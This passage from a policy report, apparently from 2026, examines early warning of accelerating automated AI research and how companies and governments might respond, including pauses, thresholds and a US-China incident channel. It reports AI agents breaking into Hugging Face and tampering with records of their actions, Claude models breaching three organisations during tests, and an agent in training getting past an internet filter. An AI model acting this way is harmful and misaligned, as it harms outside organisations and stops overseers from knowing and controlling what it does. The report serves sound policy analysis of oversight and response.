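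Anthropic reached the same conclusion five days later and disclosed it in a filing with the American financial regulator while preparing to sell shares to the public. Zinner compares three versions of the filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

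The day before, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). In the safety document for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic says it doesn't think the model meets the threshold, though it is uncertain. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

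The best feature of this episode for early warning is that Anthropic was willing to act on an expectation, since benchmark trends confirm an acceleration late. But outsiders can't check an expectation without seeing the forecasts behind it, and Anthropic's redactions kept METR from describing those forecasts. The filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic means or how much faster it expects progress to become.

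Little visible action had followed by 12 November, when Zinner's article appeared. He found no separate announcement from Anthropic, which wrote in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications". In a statement that ETV Bharat published in full, Sam McCandlish had promised new security measures and a report on where the company stood against its policy. The policy's plan for this stage includes an "eyes on everything" system, in which Anthropic logs all critical development work and uses AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. The system could help Anthropic catch a model that sabotages its research, but it wouldn't slow the research down.

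Under its policy, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis once it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than the models it has already analysed. This deadline may not apply to a determination about future models.

### A warning that came from harm

The attack on Hugging Face in July led to a much clearer response, but OpenAI learned of its agents' part in it only after the harm was done. Besides breaking into the company, the agents tried to tamper with the records of their actions, according to Chan and colleagues. The table shows how long each step took. The dates for the training pauses come from Axios and OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

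| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days after the attack ended |
|---|---|---|
| 13 July | The attack ends | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it | 3 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them | 7 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training of its latest models for two weeks | 36 |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish reports on the attack | 44 |
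| 28 August | OpenAI goes ahead with its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it had kept on hold | 46 |

Anthropic took longer to find similar problems. On 30 July, it disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

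OpenAI reacted faster to its next incident. On 20 September, an agent in training got past an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and, by 25 September, promised to pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

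A threshold seems to have made OpenAI respond even faster. Tests in August suggested that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking, and OpenAI restricted internal use of the model the day after reaching that conclusion. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Hugging Face attack had already put the company on alert. But when a score crosses a threshold set in advance, staff don't have to argue about whether it matters, whereas after discovering an attack, they first have to work out what happened.

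### Who would respond in government

No single federal office would receive the warning. The risk summaries that state laws require go to state offices. Federal expertise is at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that replaced the US AI Safety Institute. It can test models that companies offer it, but can't order a company to stop using one.

IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) proposes strengthening CAISI. It asks Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and the authority to advise senior officials and frontier companies directly, and it asks the White House to settle which agency does what. The budget would pay for a serious testing body, but it is tiny compared with the spending of the companies that body would have to watch. Observer reports that Anthropic has $70.7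 billion in purchases and leases due in the year to September 2027, nearly all for computing, which is about $84 million every ten hours.

Britain has the strongest record of measurement. AISI had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, and in February 2026 it worked out how much faster models' hacking skills were improving. But it tests models by agreement with their developers and has no legal power to delay a model. Google DeepMind is based in London, but most other frontier developers are abroad, so a British minister with an urgent warning would mostly have to persuade others to act.

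The European Commission has more power. Its AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, though many worked on other parts of the AI Act. Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. A panel of independent scientists can also send it a formal alert. But a ban on sales in Europe would not affect a model that a company uses only for its own research in California.

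All three governments could prepare cheaply. Chan and colleagues suggest emergency plans, war games that simulate an intelligence explosion, and arrangements with data centre operators to pause particular AI research jobs. The arrangements with operators seem especially useful, because an official could stop the risky work without shutting down a data centre that also serves hospitals and banks.

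### A channel to Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on advanced AI and a shared channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

The channel would be most useful in a case like the Hugging Face attack. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese company, Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack by the US government, and a quick message could prevent that misunderstanding. But the American company would first have to find out what its agents had done, which took OpenAI a week.

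News of an acceleration is harder to share. Chan and colleagues warn that a country might threaten or take pre-emptive action if it thought a rival was about to gain a decisive lead. American officials would have a reason to keep quiet about a company whose research had doubled in pace, but they may not be able to keep it secret, since anyone in Beijing could read Anthropic's filing. Fist and colleagues recommend using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid capability gains and to prepare ways of verifying them. If both sides agreed beforehand on what each would report, a message about an acceleration would look less like a threat.

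### Fixed responses and judgement

If the response is fixed in advance, nobody has to choose it at the worst moment. Anthropic met its threshold in the same month that it planned to go public. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian report, mentions a letter in which the founders told investors that safety might require slower progress. Observer adds that the founders would keep 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so outside shareholders would struggle to overrule a pause. But Anthropic would still owe its computing bills during a pause, and it would take unusual resolve to leave expensive chips idle because of a forecast.

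Fist and colleagues propose an "if-then" rule that would make this easier. The government would specify beforehand which kinds of automated research are dangerous and at what level. If a company crossed the threshold, it would have an incentive to move staff and chips to serving customers, building applications or making automated research safer. The company would keep earning money from the chips, and AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

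The case for judgement is that nobody yet knows where to set the threshold. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control, and Anthropic revised its own threshold twice within five months of the February rewrite. Whether an automatic rule set at 2 is triggered could also depend on the choice of statistical method. Chan and colleagues worry that a government could abuse its power, for example by slowing every company except a favourite. That risk seems greater under judgement than under a published rule, because officials would have to break the rule openly to make an exception.

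Stock exchanges combine automatic rules with human judgement. If the main American share index falls 7% in a day, trading stops automatically for 15 minutes, which gives people time to find out whether the fall is justified. An AI version could make less disruptive steps automatic and leave more disruptive ones to judgement. For example, at 1.5 times the normal pace, a company would have to show officials its unredacted forecasts within a week. At twice the pace, it would be barred from giving its agents new permissions for 30 days, while a named official decided whether to order anything stronger. Anthropic's policy would allow something similar, since it suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds could trigger milder measures.

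### What a false alarm costs

A rough calculation helps to show when acting is worthwhile. Suppose a pause costs *C* whether or not the warning is genuine. If it is genuine, the pause has a chance *q* of preventing a loss *L*. With *p* for the probability that the warning is genuine, pausing makes sense when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*

Anthropic's computing commitments come to about $5.9 billion a month. Suppose a month's pause in training leaves half of that capacity idle while the rest serves customers, so the pause costs about $3 billion. If the pause had a 50% chance of preventing a $300 billion disaster, it would be worth ordering when the warning had more than a 2% chance of being genuine. If it had only a 5% chance of preventing the disaster, because competitors kept training, the warning would need at least a 20% chance of being genuine. The value of a pause therefore depends as much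 on whether competitors join it as on how good the evidence is.

The calculation leaves out some drawbacks of pausing. Fist and colleagues point out that slower progress could delay new medicines and economic growth, and people will stop obeying alarms that are usually false. The calculation also includes only two options, pausing now or never pausing, although an official could often wait for better evidence.

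Waiting is most dangerous just before an irreversible step. *The Closing Window* rates most failures of regulation as reversible or merely difficult to reverse, but rates training a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to undo. It also argues that governments should act conservatively because they may be unable to tell when they are about to lose their last chance to intervene. That argument alone would justify stopping at any time, so it is more useful as advice about when to stop. If a warning arrives a week before a company starts a training run that might produce such a model, a month's delay gives officials time to examine the evidence while they can still prevent the run.
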